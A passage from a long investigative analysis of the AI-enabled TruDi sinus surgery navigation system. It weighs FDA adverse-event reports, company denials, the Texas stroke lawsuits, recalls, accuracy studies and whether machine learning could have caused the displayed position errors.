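Medtronic's answer also does not show how often its software makes mistakes. By the company's own figures for one model, the AI discards 1.8% of true alerts for atrial fibrillation, so 1,000 true alerts would produce 18 errors, more than the number of reports. A clinic that never receives an alert has little reason to report it missing, so a small number of reports is weak evidence that this kind of failure is rare.

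Samsung Medison denied that the complaint about its fetal ultrasound software indicates any safety issue. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint, since a wrong label could mislead an examination if nobody corrects it. The company would have been on firmer ground saying that the complaint does not establish a safety problem. It added that the FDA had not asked for any action, but the agency receives far too many reports to request action on most of them. The health department's spokesperson did not answer Reuters' questions about the software.

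Johnson & Johnson referred Reuters to Integra without denying or admitting anything about TruDi. Integra is the natural contact because it now sells the product, but Johnson & Johnson owned Acclarent for more than half of the AI period and for all of the years before it. In the 2023 recall, customers returned their forms to a Johnson & Johnson email address. Johnson & Johnson's current or former staff are likely to know more than Integra about how the company tested the AI and handled the early complaints.

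### How well Integra's reply holds up

Integra told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation where an adverse event occurred. It also said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the TruDi system, AI technology and any alleged injuries.

The main point of the first claim is sound. Under federal regulations, filing a report is not an admission that a device caused or contributed to an event. The FDA adds that a cause is especially hard to establish if nobody has verified the circumstances or examined the device. Critics who read each report as an admission would be unfair to a company that reports every doubtful case, as the rules encourage.

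But Integra's "nothing more" is wrong for the TruDi reports as Reuters described them. Most of the injury cases allegedly involved the system showing an instrument in the wrong place, which is an allegation about what the device did, whether or not it is correct. Integra's description would fit reports with the MAUDE code for events in which nobody identified a problem with the device or its use. openFDA, the FDA's public data service, shows 71,178 reports with that code between June and October 2026.

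Integra's description fits the malfunction reports even less well. A malfunction can be reportable even if no patient was harmed, because the test is what would be likely to happen if it recurred. TruDi has at least 100 reports and at least 10 injured people, so malfunctions probably make up most of its total, as they do for the whole class. If TruDi follows the general pattern, the companies behind it filed most of these reports themselves, after deciding that the events met the FDA's threshold for reporting.

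Integra's second claim covers both the AI and the navigation system, and the evidence on the two differs. The part about the AI is consistent with what Reuters found in the FDA's files, because Reuters described no report in which an investigation had traced an injury to the machine-learning software. The sealed court records may contain stronger evidence.

The claim is less convincing about the navigation system as a whole. Acclarent, which Integra later bought, acknowledged in its 2023 recall that certain TruDi software could show the tip of a curette in the wrong place, and that this might lead to a leak of cerebrospinal fluid or damage to the base of the skull. The notice does not connect the fault to any particular patient, but it is credible evidence that the system could fail in a way that causes this kind of injury.

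An unverified report can neither establish nor rule out that a device caused an injury, so Integra cannot use the weakness of the reports as evidence that TruDi is safe. Ruling out the device as a cause would require examining it, its logs and the patient's scan. In the statements Reuters quoted, Integra did not say how many of the reported cases it had examined in this way, or what it had found.

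Integra LifeSciences filed its annual note on legal risks, *Commitments and Contingencies*, on 26 February 2026, 17 days after the investigation appeared. The note describes an arbitration over an earlier acquisition and several shareholder lawsuits, but it refers to product liability cases only in general terms and does not mention TruDi or Acclarent. Management considered the company's legal matters to be covered by insurance or other protection, or unlikely to have a material effect on its finances. The omission of TruDi and Acclarent may mean that Integra expects the Texas cases to cost it little, but it does not show what happened in the operations.

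Integra is well placed to provide the data missing from Reuters' comparison. It sells the disposable instruments that surgeons use with TruDi, so it should be able to estimate the number of operations in each year since it bought Acclarent, and Acclarent's older sales records may cover earlier years. Integra could also say how many systems had the AI features and publish the results of its own examinations of reported cases. This information could support its denial far better than pointing out that MAUDE reports do not prove causes.

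## What the Texas court records add

In a lawsuit, lawyers can obtain much of what the FDA's reports lack by questioning the surgeon under oath, demanding a company's internal emails and having an expert examine the device. The two stroke patients' suits in Texas could therefore reveal more than the reports do, but protective orders keep important evidence from the public. The public record consists mainly of the claims in the two suits, an appeals court's 2024 opinion and limited information about later disputes over evidence.

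### Two operations by one surgeon

In June 2022, Marc Dean performed a balloon sinuplasty on Erin Ralph at a hospital in Fort Worth. Ralph alleges in her suit that TruDi "misled and misdirected" Dean about the position of his instruments, that the operation injured a carotid artery, and that a blood clot formed. Her stroke became apparent only after she left the hospital. More than a year later, Ralph said she still found it hard to walk without a brace, Reuters reported.

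The same surgeon performed the same operation on Donna Fernihough on 19 May 2023, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI-Enabled TruDi Navigation System Was Alleged to Have Contributed to Patient's Stroke* (2026). She alleges in her suit that a carotid artery "blew" and that blood landed on an Acclarent representative who was watching. She had a stroke that day. If the representative was there, Acclarent learned of the injury at once, and the representative may have seen what was on the screen.

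The AI Incident Database's entries on the two patients are not independent evidence. The only news reports attached to Fernihough's entry are the Reuters investigation and the Futurism article that retold it. A later version of Erin Ralph's entry names Integra among the system's alleged developers, although Integra bought Acclarent only after both operations.

### What the suits allege

Ralph sued in a state court in Dallas County and Fernihough in the federal court in Fort Worth. Both named Acclarent and other defendants.

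Fernihough's suit alleges that in 2021 Jeff Hopkins, then Acclarent's president, was pushing to add AI to TruDi "as a marketing tool", so that the company could claim to have new technology. It also alleges that when Acclarent officials approached Dean about the plan, he warned them of issues they needed to resolve. Acclarent then allegedly lowered its safety standards to rush the technology to market, and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of it. Hopkins did not respond to Reuters, which could not establish whether Dean gave the warning.

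If true, these claims would bear mainly on whether Acclarent was careless. They would not show that the AI caused either stroke, since a company can add a feature for marketing reasons and still build it well. The alleged warning matters more, and would be directly relevant if it was about the software drawing boundaries in the wrong place rather than, say, awkward menus. It is also odd that Dean used TruDi in both operations after allegedly warning the company. He may have believed that Acclarent had fixed the problems, or that they did not affect this kind of surgery.

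The suits' claims about causation are carefully worded. According to one, TruDi was "arguably safer" before the AI. Fernihough's suit alleges that the AI "caused or exacerbated" a tendency to be inaccurate, and "exacerbated" allows for the possibility that the system was already unreliable. Lawyers often plead alternatives like this so that a claim survives if the evidence supports only one of them. But the difference matters for judging the AI, because if the magnetic tracking or the registration failed, as either could have before 2021, the strokes are not evidence against machine learning.

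### What "80% accuracy" could mean

Without knowing what Acclarent measured, nobody can judge whether a goal of 80% was too low for software used next to the brain. The figure could be the share of scans with acceptable outlines, the share of structures the software found, the share of routes that avoided bone, or how closely the outlines matched an expert's.

Even the last of these is ambiguous. Developers often score an outline by doubling the volume it shares with the expert's outline and dividing by the sum of the two outlines' volumes, so a perfect match scores 100%. For an artery 5 millimetres wide, an outline that is about half a millimetre too tight all the way round scores 80%, and so does one that is perfect along two-thirds of the artery and missing from the rest. The first error is well within the 2-millimetre navigation accuracy that TruDi's makers specify, but the second could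 leave a surgeon without a warning beside the unmarked stretch.

Another common method is to count the points in the scan that the software labels correctly. An artery fills so little of a head scan that software that never marked it would still label more than 99% of the points correctly, so 80% would be a very poor score by this measure.

The finished software may also have done better or worse than the goal. The consequences of an error also depend on whether anyone can correct it. The FDA cleared the version with editable outlines two months after Fernihough's operation, so Dean may have had no way to fix an inaccurate outline in either case.

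### Acclarent's defence and the surgeon's fees

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. It also says that it did not design or manufacture TruDi but only distributed it.

The FDA documents for the second version partly support this, since they name another company as the manufacturer. The documents for the first version, which Innolitics republishes, name Acclarent as the applicant, but the applicant isn't always the manufacturer. Acclarent's role in the design is less clear, because it developed TruDi with Biosense Webster, and Fernihough alleges that Acclarent's president pushed for the AI.

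The distinction could decide who pays, because Texas law generally protects a company that only sold a defective product, but not one that helped design it or knew of the defect. The claims about Hopkins and the warning therefore matter to this defence as well. A win for Acclarent on this point would not show that TruDi guided Dean correctly. Fernihough has also sued several manufacturers, which could not use the same argument.

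Dean began consulting for Acclarent in 2014 and received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from the company through 2024, according to the federal database Open Payments. At least $135,000 of that related to TruDi. Integra told Reuters that Dean is no longer a TruDi consultant and that the payments to him after it bought Acclarent were for meals. Dean's attorney said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the continuing litigation.

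The fees gave Dean a reason to favour TruDi, but they do not show that money influenced his choice of device or that he used it badly. They do complicate his role as a witness, because he had an interest in defending the product as a paid consultant and in blaming it as a surgeon whose patients had strokes. His work for Acclarent also put him in a good position to know about any faults, so a written warning from him in 2021 would be strong evidence that the company knew of a problem.

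### Why a court refused Ralph an early deposition

The most detailed public record comes from a dispute that began before Ralph sued Acclarent. On 15 August 2023, she asked a Texas court to let her investigate a possible claim, according to Bishop's *AI Litigation Update*, a note from the law firm Manatt. Texas's Rule 202 allows a judge to order a deposition, in which a witness answers questions under oath, before a lawsuit is filed. Ralph wanted to question an Acclarent representative and obtain a broad range of documents.

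Justice Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, set out the three explanations she was considering:

- Dean had been negligent, including in how he used the device.
- The doctor responsible for neuromonitoring, which tracks a patient's nerve signals during surgery, had misread the information or failed to pass it on properly.
- The navigation system was defective, particularly because it used AI to map the sinus and show the surgeon where he was.

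Ralph already had a sworn statement from Dean and a deposition from the neuromonitoring company's representative, but her lawyer told the trial court that these were inconclusive about the cause of her injury. The representative had indicated that the monitoring seemed to work properly. The lawyer said Dean's records showed that he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery in either instance". The opinion does not explain "either instance", which could mean the operations on both patients or two moments in Ralph's operation.

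That remark is the best public clue that the screen misled Dean, but it is not strong evidence. A misplaced instrument icon would explain why he did not know he was near the artery, but he could also have misread a correct display, or relied on the camera and not looked at the display at that moment. The remark is a lawyer's summary of records that the public cannot see, and Dean wrote those records himself. Nor can anyone conclude that the device was at fault by ruling out other causes, because the assurance that the monitoring worked came from the company that provided it.

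The lawyer also mentioned a voluntary recall and complaints that surgeons were ending up in the wrong parts of the sinus. He wanted to know who had redesigned the software, and who had checked that it was not "making predictive guesses about the anatomy". Machine-learning software has to guess in a sense, because it estimates boundaries from earlier examples. It would be more useful to know how far this software's estimates were from the real boundaries, and how Acclarent tested them.

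The trial court granted Ralph's request on 29 April 2024. Acclarent asked the appeals court in Fort Worth to intervene, and on 7 June three justices ruled for the company. Under Rule 202, Ralph had to show that the likely benefit of an early deposition outweighed the burden on Acclarent. The justices found that her petition mostly repeated the wording of the rule and did not explain why she needed the deposition before suing. They also found her lawyer's statements in court insufficient, even if they counted as evidence.

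Acclarent had offered a sworn statement on who supplied the AI and whether the FDA had approved its inclusion, which did not help Ralph's case. His lawyer insisted that only a deposition would make that information accurate and complete. He also argued that finding the documents would not be much of a burden, because a company specialising in AI could have its AI look for them. The justices were not persuaded and ordered the trial court to reverse its decision. In the accompanying judgment, Walker ordered Ralph to pay the costs of the proceeding.

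In a procedural ruling, the justices decided that Ralph could not question Acclarent before suing. They did not consider whether the AI was at fault. Walker's statement in the opinion that Ralph's lawyer had "admitted that she had already obtained evidence of NBDS defects" could mislead a reader who saw it in isolation. NBDS is Acclarent's navigated balloon system, and the "evidence" was the complaints, the recall and the lawyer's stated belief that the AI could misguide a surgeon. The court cited it to show that Ralph already had material for a lawsuit, not because it agreed that the device was defective.

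Acclarent argued that Ralph had more than enough evidence to sue. Its current owner, Integra, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. These positions are compatible because filing a lawsuit takes much less evidence than winning one.

Ralph's deadline for suing Acclarent was 21 June 2024, two weeks after the ruling, according to her lawyer. She also feared that federal law would override her claim, and that Acclarent would move the case to federal court and immediately ask for its dismissal. The number of her Dallas County case shows that it dates from 2024.

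In January 2025 Ralph asked the Dallas court to compel Dean to provide evidence. The title of that motion, which the AI Incident Database cites, calls Dean a "nonparty", so he was not a defendant in the suit at that point. Patients leave doctors out of lawsuits for many reasons, so this does not show that Ralph had ruled out a mistake by the surgeon. Acclarent can also still argue that Dean caused the injury. As Bishop noted, it is an open question how courts will divide liability among the AI's supplier, the manufacturer and the clinician.

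### What the sealed evidence could reveal

On 11 February 2026, two days after the Reuters investigation appeared, the legal news service Mealey's published *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026), which describes a dispute in a Fort Worth federal case that matches Fernihough's. One side had filed a motion to compel, which asks a judge to make an opponent hand over evidence. The judge urged the parties to resolve the dispute themselves and warned them of the dangers of failing to do so. Nearly three years after the operation, they were still arguing over what evidence each side had to produce. As of early December 2026, no outlet appears to have reported a trial, a settlement or a ruling on the AI's role in either case.

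Protective orders cover Dean's records in Ralph's case and the material submitted to support Fernihough's claims. Courts often issue such orders to protect medical privacy and trade secrets, so the secrecy does not imply that the evidence is damaging. The table lists records that could help settle the main questions, if they exist.

| Question | Records that could answer it | What the answer would change |
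|---|---|---|
| Were TruSeg or TruPath running? | System settings and logs | If neither was running, their output could not have misled Dean, though an ordinary bug in the same software still could have |
| Did the screen show the instrument in the wrong place? | Screen recordings, registration data and scans of the injury | It would help to separate a navigation error from a surgical one |
| Did the software outline the anatomy wrongly? | The scan from before the operation, with the automatic outlines | A serious error near the artery would point to the machine learning |
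| What did Dean warn Acclarent about? | Emails and meeting notes from 2021 | A warning about the same fault would show that the company knew of it |
| What did the 80% measure? | Test plans and results | The figure would become possible to interpret |
| Who designed the AI? | Contracts and engineering records | They would test the claim that Acclarent only distributed TruDi |

The first row matters most because the plaintiffs in both suits blame the AI, but nothing public establishes that Dean was using either AI feature when the arteries were injured. TruDi can track instruments without either feature.

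### What two patients of one surgeon can show

Dean performed the same operation on Ralph and Fernihough, 11 months apart, using the same navigation system. Each patient allegedly suffered an injury to a carotid artery. That looks like more than bad luck, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many such operations Dean performed, which is not public.

Suppose, for illustration, that the normal risk of this injury is 1 in 2,000 and that a surgeon operates 300 times in 11 months. The chance of two or more injuries is then about 1%, so among several hundred equally busy surgeons, a few would have that many by chance. Dean's cases drew attention because two patients had strokes, so the result is less striking than it would be for a surgeon picked at random.

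Even if chance were ruled out, two injuries under one surgeon could result from a faulty device, faulty technique or unusually difficult cases. To tell these apart, an investigator would need Dean's results with TruDi before it had AI, his results without TruDi, and other surgeons' results with the same software. If other surgeons' patients had similar injuries with that software, Dean's technique would be a less likely explanation.

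Ralph and Fernihough are already among the at least 10 injured people Reuters counted in the FDA reports, so their lawsuits do not add to the total. Most of those cases, meaning at least six, allegedly involved a wrong instrument location, and at least four of these were operations on other patients. If other surgeons performed those operations, the case against the navigation system becomes stronger, though not necessarily the case against its AI. Reuters did not report who performed them.

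If the records from either case showed the icon several millimetres from the real tip, that one operation would prove that TruDi can fail in this way during surgery on a patient, which the report counts cannot do. If they showed an outline that left out part of the artery, they would prove that the machine-learning software can also fail during surgery. If Dean had relied on that outline, the records would be direct evidence that the AI contributed to a stroke.

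## Whether the machine-learning software could have caused the errors

Most of the reported TruDi injuries allegedly involved an instrument that was not where the screen showed it. Machine learning can directly cause that error only if the system uses its output to calculate the instrument's position. The FDA's public documents on TruDi describe this calculation without mentioning machine learning, but they are too brief to rule it out. They also show that the system displayed wrong positions for ordinary reasons, both before and after Acclarent added the AI.

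### How the position on the screen can go wrong

A CT scan divides the head into small blocks called voxels and cannot show detail finer than a block. Half a millimetre is a typical slice thickness for this kind of surgery. The scan is taken before the operation, so it does not change as the surgeon removes bone and tissue.

According to *Precision of a Novel Craniofacial Surgical Navigation System Based on Augmented Reality*, registration, which aligns the head with the scan, affects accuracy most because every later position depends on it. With TruDi, the surgeon collects a few hundred points on the patient's face, and pressing too hard with the probe dents the skin and makes the alignment less accurate.

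A navigation system's match to the patient can be good at the face and still poor deep in the head. If the match is rotated by one degree, a point 10 centimetres from the centre of rotation is off by 1.7 millimetres. *Choosing a Surgical Navigation System that Fits Your ENT Practice* (Saltsgaver, 2025) excerpts a podcast in which Raj Sindwani, a sinus surgeon at the Cleveland Clinic, described this problem. Stryker, a rival maker of navigation systems, supported the podcast. Sindwani said that surgeons register on the face but operate much deeper. He advised them to ignore the accuracy score on the screen once the system lets them proceed, because it is an average and sometimes isn't in millimetres. Instead, he advised touching a known landmark, such as the back wall of the maxillary sinus in the cheek, and checking that the screen shows the correct position.

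Each tool also needs calibration, which gives the software the tip's position and direction relative to the sensor. A calibration error can put the icon in the wrong place or point it in the wrong direction. The makers tested the second version of TruDi to an angular accuracy of 6 degrees, according to the clearance papers republished by Innolitics. An error of that size would misplace a point 10 millimetres from the sensor by about a millimetre.

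Magnetic tracking has its own errors, since metal objects near the head can distort the field. The tracker on the patient's forehead can also slip, which shifts every tracked position. *Novel microscope-based visual display and nasopharyngeal registration for auditory brainstem implantation* cites movements of up to 3 millimetres for trackers stuck to the skin. It also describes a "silent loss of accuracy" during surgery, in which the navigation drifts unnoticed.

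Finally, the software draws the icon. TruDi updates ten times a second, so a tip moving at 20 millimetres a second travels 2 millimetres between updates. A programming fault at this stage can also put the icon in the wrong place even when the tracker measured the position correctly.

These errors don't simply add up, because they often point in different directions. In *Image-guidance in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, researchers simulated a system that tracks instruments with cameras. Tracking contributed an error of 1.3 millimetres and registration 1.1, but the total was only 1.7. Independent errors combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle:

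√(1.3² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.7.

The rule also applies to magnetic tracking, though with different figures, and it means the largest error mostly determines the total. If a forehead tracker slipped by 3 millimetres, the 1.2-millimetre error from TruDi's simulated operation would raise the typical total only to about 3.2 millimetres.

TruDi could also give a dangerous reading without being faulty. Its specification allows a root-mean-square error of 2 millimetres. If a system only just met that specification, and its errors followed a normal distribution equally in every direction, about 8% of readings would be off by more than 3 millimetres and 0.7% by more than 4. Errors that large could be enough to cause an injury next to the carotid artery.

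### What TruSeg and TruPath add

During the operation, TruDi uses TruSeg's outlines for its proximity warnings. Charles Ebert, a surgeon and Acclarent consultant, called structures outlined for this purpose "anti-targets" (Kean, 2022).

A warning depends on both the artery's outline and the position of the instrument's tip. Suppose the warning should sound when the tip is 3 millimetres from the artery. If the machine-learning software draws the outline 1 millimetre too small and the navigation system shows the tip 2 millimetres too far away, the warning sounds only when the instrument touches the artery. With a perfect outline, it would still sound only 1 millimetre from the artery.

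TruPath's route may not involve machine learning at all. Biosense Webster's Israeli company, which manufactured TruDi, holds a patent on finding surgical routes through the head. The method that Palti, Bettan and colleagues (2022), in *Three dimensional mapping system for cranial surgical pathways with semi-targets and method*, describe works roughly like this:

1. The user marks an entry point and a target on the scan, and an intermediate point between them.
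2. Starting from one end, the software looks at the voxels next to the current one.
3. It gives each neighbour a weight, based on its distance from the points at either end of that stretch and with a penalty for being close to dense material.
4. It moves to the neighbour with the best weight, repeats the process until it reaches the other end, and highlights the route.

In one version of the method, "close" means within 0.8 millimetres and "dense" means above −500 on the Hounsfield scale, which measures density on CT scans. Air is at −1,000 and water at 0, so this threshold treats both soft tissue and bone as obstacles. Pinsky, Gliner and Palti describe a related method in *EFFICIENT AUTOMATIC FINDING OF MINIMAL EAR-NOSE-THROAT (ENT) PATH FOR PROBE*. It identifies the voxels a probe could pass through and searches backwards from the end point.

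Neither patented method needs to learn from examples. Companies often patent methods they don't use, so the patents do not establish how TruPath works. Acclarent said in its launch statement, published by Surgical Robotics Technology, that the package used "a machine learning algorithm", but did not say which feature used it. If TruPath follows fixed rules, only TruSeg uses machine learning.

Software that uses fixed rules can also make mistakes. Thin bone that only partly fills a voxel looks less dense on the scan, so a program that identifies bone by the density of solid bone might miss it and draw a route through it. That mistake would mislead a surgeon about where to go, but not about where the instrument is.

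### Whether machine learning affects the displayed position

In the clearance papers for the second and third versions, magnetic tracking and registration determine the position of the tip. According to Innolitics, the makers described the third version's tracking technology as the same as the second's. They listed manual editing of the segmentation and a three-dimensional view of the path separately, as software enhancements.

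The accuracy figures also provide little evidence that the AI made the tracking worse. In simulated operations, the average error rose from 1.1 millimetres in the second version to 1.2 in the third. It had risen more between the first and second versions, from 0.63 millimetres to 1.1, according to the comparison table republished by Innolitics. The FDA cleared the second version more than a year before Acclarent launched the AI. The makers may have changed the test between versions, since the second was also meant for surgery at the base of the skull.

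Machine learning could most plausibly have affected the instrument's displayed position through registration, the step that aligns the CT scan with the magnetic tracker. *ENT IMAGE REGISTRATION* (European Patent Office, 2021), a patent from TruDi's manufacturer, covers software that finds the patient's eyes on the scan and uses the line between them to help with this alignment. TruSeg also finds the eyes. If TruDi used a machine-learned outline of the eyes for registration, a mistake in that outline could shift the instrument icon wherever the instrument was in the head.

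The idea that TruDi uses machine learning for registration is speculation, but the technology exists. *Deep Learning-Based Fine-Tuning Approach of Coarse Registration*, by Lee, Choi and Mun, describes a trained model inserted between the rough and fine stages of registration for ear, nose and throat surgery to make registration more accurate. The European patent is not evidence that TruDi's registration uses machine learning, because the patent claims priority from an American application of September 2016 and software can find eyes with simple rules. The FDA papers mention only registration with a probe.

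The most likely reading of these documents is that machine learning affects the outlines, the warnings and perhaps the route, but not the position of the tip. They do not settle the question, because a clearance summary is only a few pages long and need not describe every algorithm. Biosense Webster could settle it by publishing a diagram showing which data each part of the software uses.

The update that added the AI could also have moved the icon even if the machine-learning software made no mistake, because changing one part of a program can break another. A patient hurt by such a fault would, in an ordinary sense, have been hurt by the AI upgrade, and one of the Texas suits is worded broadly enough to cover this. But fixing the problem would take better software testing rather than better training data.

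### Which clearance covered the AI

Acclarent launched TruSeg and TruPath in 2021, between two clearances of the navigation system. The FDA cleared the second version (K192397) in January 2020 after a 149-day review and the third (K231862) in July 2023 after 28 days. The public summary for the second version mentions neither automatic outlines nor calculated routes.

Beudamed's list of Acclarent's clearances shows only two instruments in between, a curette and a shaver blade. The list leaves out a TruDi probe that the FDA cleared in March 2020, so it may be missing others. Biosense Webster, not Acclarent, applied for clearance of the second version, so any separate application for the AI could also be under Biosense Webster's name.

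Still, the evidence points to the 2020 clearance. The FDA record of the September 2023 recall, which concerns software from the AI period, cites K192397. The papers for the third version also describe manual editing as an addition to the second version, which implies that the second version could already outline anatomy automatically.

The makers therefore probably added the AI without a new clearance. FDA rules allow this if a change could not significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer makes that judgement first. If so, FDA reviewers may not have examined TruSeg before surgeons started using it. The first TruDi clearance summary to mention segmentation dates from the summer of 2023, after both stroke patients' operations.

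For the second version, the makers submitted electrical and safety tests, a comparison of measured locations with those of a precise robot, tests of the software's functions, a simulated operation and trials on cadavers. The summary for the third version lists similar tests, but no electrical design tests or cadaver trials. Neither summary shows how often the software outlined a structure correctly, how many scans the makers used or whose outlines they compared with the software's. The makers may have done such tests and left them out, but the published evidence that TruDi could locate an instrument does not show whether TruSeg could locate an artery.

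### Three recalls for wrong positions

Acclarent has recalled TruDi equipment three times because the display could be wrong. The table's sources are RegDataLab (2020) for the first recall, RegDataLab (2021) for the second and the FDA's record for the third.

| Start of recall | Products | Fault | Stated hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2019 | Suction instruments from three lots; 14 listed for the straight model | Calibration errors made the display show the tip pointing the wrong way | None given |
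| 12 November 2021 | 1,543 suction instruments | Incorrect calibration meant they might not meet the accuracy specification | Delay, reversible tissue damage, damage to the carotid artery or optic nerve, leak of cerebrospinal fluid |
| 21 September 2023 | 141 systems with software version 2.3.1, when used with certain curettes | The display showed the curette's tip in the wrong place | Longer surgery, leak of cerebrospinal fluid, impaired vision, damage to the base of the skull |

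None of the three records mentions AI. The 2019 recall cannot have involved AI, because Acclarent had not yet added it. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0826-2020* (2020) lists the same calibration fault for a model with a 90-degree tip.

The instruments in the 2021 recall were older than the AI launch, although the recall began within weeks of it. Their lot numbers appear to start with the date of manufacture. If so, the 47 recalled lots date from 12 March 2019 to 7 July 2021, and 34 of them are from 2019. The first recall evidently did not end the calibration problems, because the earliest of these lots dates from six days after it began.

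Surgeons were using miscalibrated instruments during the years when the FDA received only eight reports about TruDi, so the low early count in Reuters' comparison does not show that the system was accurate before it had AI. Surgeons may have missed the errors or not complained about them.

The 2023 recall is the most relevant because it involved software from the AI period and a wrong tip position, the same kind of error as in most of the injury reports. The FDA lists the cause as "Software Design Change" but can still revise that finding while the recall is open. The record does not identify the change or give the size of the error.

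The details suggest that machine learning did not cause the errors. The fault appeared when surgeons used particular curettes, and TruSeg's outline of a patient's anatomy should be the same whichever tool the surgeon uses. Acclarent also told customers to keep their curettes and wait for version 2.3.2 of the software. This suggests that the software contained wrong information about the shape or calibration of the curette, and that correcting it was enough to fix the fault. It is unknown whether the programmers introduced that mistake while working on the AI features.

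These recalls do not explain every injury. Both stroke patients had balloon operations. Acclarent sells a separate navigated instrument for these operations, as Johnson & Johnson (2018) announced at TruDi's launch, and none of the recalls covers it. The suction and curette faults could have contributed to these patients' injuries only if the surgeon also used one of the affected tools.

### How accurate TruDi was in routine surgery

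*Semi-Quantitative Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (Allen, Talmadge and Citardi, 2024), a study from the University of Texas in Houston, is the best published evidence on TruDi's accuracy in patients. It covers operations from August to December 2022, during the AI period, with version 2.3 of the software. The study measured target registration error, the distance between an instrument's true position and its position on the screen.

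The surgeons rested the tip of an instrument against a sinus wall and saved a screenshot. They did this 98 times in 20 patients. If the navigation was accurate, the screenshot would show the tip touching the wall. One surgeon later estimated the gap between the tip and the wall by eye, using the tool's icon as a ruler. To measure the gap separately, the researchers found the same moment in TruDi's log, placed a marker at the recorded position and enlarged it until it touched the nearest bone.

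The average error was 0.93 millimetres in the log measurements and 0.84 in the estimates by eye. About 80% of the readings were 1 millimetre or less, and the largest measured error was 3 millimetres. According to UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024), the study's senior author, Martin Citardi, puts the ideal below 1 millimetre but says that real-world error seems to exceed 1.5 and that some surgeons report more than 3. TruDi's results were good by that standard. *Navigation accuracy after automatic- and hybrid-surface registration* gives a range of 0.5 to 2.77 millimetres for earlier clinical results, but warns that researchers measure accuracy in too many ways to compare the results directly.

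Errors were much larger when a trainee performed the registration, averaging 1.5 millimetres compared with 0.81 when a senior surgeon did. In the sphenoid sinus, beside the carotid arteries, the averages were 1.8 and 0.81, although that difference could be due to chance. Trainees probably registered only about four of the 20 patients. Citardi said that the person who does the registration is often the least experienced in the room.

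The method could understate TruDi's error. If the icon was displaced along a wall rather than away from it, the nearest bone would still be close and the measured error would be small. The researchers reduced this problem by preferring spots where the tip touched two or three surfaces. The method could also overstate the error, because TruDi tracks the centre of the tip, which on the 1.4-millimetre probe is 0.7 millimetres from anything it touches. Allen and colleagues describe no correction for this in the log measurements, so part of the average error may come from the width of the tool.

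Citardi also had ties to the maker. Johnson & Johnson's launch announcement identified him as a paid consultant to Acclarent, and he was still a consultant in 2022, according to ENTtoday's *Here are some new advances in sinus navigation systems*. In 2017 his department was the first in the country to use a new Acclarent navigation platform (UTHealth, 2017). For the study, Biosense Webster's engineers supplied data from the logs, using software that is not for sale. This doesn't make the results wrong, but nobody could have checked them without the company's help.

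The results are evidence that the AI-era TruDi software did not misplace instruments by several millimetres in most operations, because this study would almost certainly have found errors that common. It could easily have missed a rare fault. Even with no error above 3 millimetres in 20 patients, the results would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with such errors in as many as 14% of patients. Surgeons used a curette for only about 11 of the readings, and the paper does not report the accuracy of those readings separately. It also does not mention TruSeg or TruPath, so it provides no evidence about the quality of the outlines.

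### Four explanations for the reported errors

An ordinary software or calibration fault is the best-documented explanation. Acclarent acknowledged that its instruments and software could show an instrument's tip in the wrong place, and it listed injuries like those in the reports. But no public record links a recalled product to a particular injured patient.

Machine learning explains the reports less well, because most of them allegedly concern the location of the instrument. But the reports may be worded imprecisely. If TruSeg drew the edge of an artery in the wrong place, a surgeon who hit it might reasonably complain that the system had given the wrong location. Reuters did not publish the text of the TruDi reports, so some could describe this kind of error. No recall or published test shows that it has happened or how rare it is.

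Surgeon error doesn't exclude a fault in the device. In the 2021 recall, Acclarent warned of injury "if the surgeon does not detect the accuracy error", so an accident might need both a bad reading and a failure to check it. Allen and colleagues found that their surgeon's estimates by eye were slightly more favourable than the log measurements, although the difference was not statistically significant. Surgeons could also check less if they took the absence of a warning from the AI as a sign of safety. That would be a harm from the AI even if every outline was correct. No published study has tested whether TruDi's users behave this way.

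Wider use of TruDi and more frequent reporting could explain much of the rise in reports, but not why a display was wrong in any one operation. New tools could also have added to the count. The FDA cleared a navigated shaver blade for TruDi in July 2022, according to Innolitics, and the blade gave surgeons another instrument that needed correct calibration.

On the present evidence, ordinary faults and poor registration are more likely than machine learning to have caused most of the wrong positions. The evidence is much weaker on whether the AI contributed to a smaller number of injuries through bad outlines or missed warnings.

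### Tests that could separate them

Investigators could use TruDi's logs to check whether the system located an instrument correctly. The system records everything that happens during an operation, and users can export the log afterwards, but they need the manufacturer's tools to replay it. Investigators could then compare the instrument's recorded path with a scan of the injury. If the path runs through the damaged spot, the position was probably right, and they would need to find out what the surgeon saw and whether a warning should have sounded. If the path misses the spot by several millimetres, the position was wrong.

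The pattern of the error would then narrow down the cause. A mismatch that affects every tool from the start suggests bad registration. One that appears partway through suggests the forehead tracker slipped or something disturbed the magnetic field. If only one tool is affected, its calibration is the most likely cause.

A laboratory could test whether the AI affects tracking by using a model head with targets at known positions. It would repeatedly register the head and touch the targets, with TruSeg and TruPath switched on in some runs and off in others. If the measured positions differ only by the normal scatter, the features do not affect tracking. Running the same test on software from before 2021, on version 2.3.1 and on later versions would reveal ordinary faults introduced by an update. If the scatter is about 0.2 millimetres, as in the makers' simulated operations, 16 registrations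 with the AI and 16 without would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-millimetre shift.

Testing the outlines would take more work, because experts would have to mark the carotid arteries, optic nerves and skull base on many scans, including scans of patients with unusual anatomy or earlier surgery, and compare their outlines with TruSeg's. They would need about 3,000 scans to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that affects one scan in 1,000.

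## Whether regulators clear AI devices too quickly

Critics of the FDA want manufacturers to test medical AI on patients before selling it. Under the 510(k) route, manufacturers usually don't have to, because the FDA compares the new device with one already on the market. Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, wrote that 98% of reviewed devices reach the market this way and called it the right approach for most of them. It is less clear that the comparison works when the new device contains AI and the old one does not.

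### How an AI device can follow one without AI

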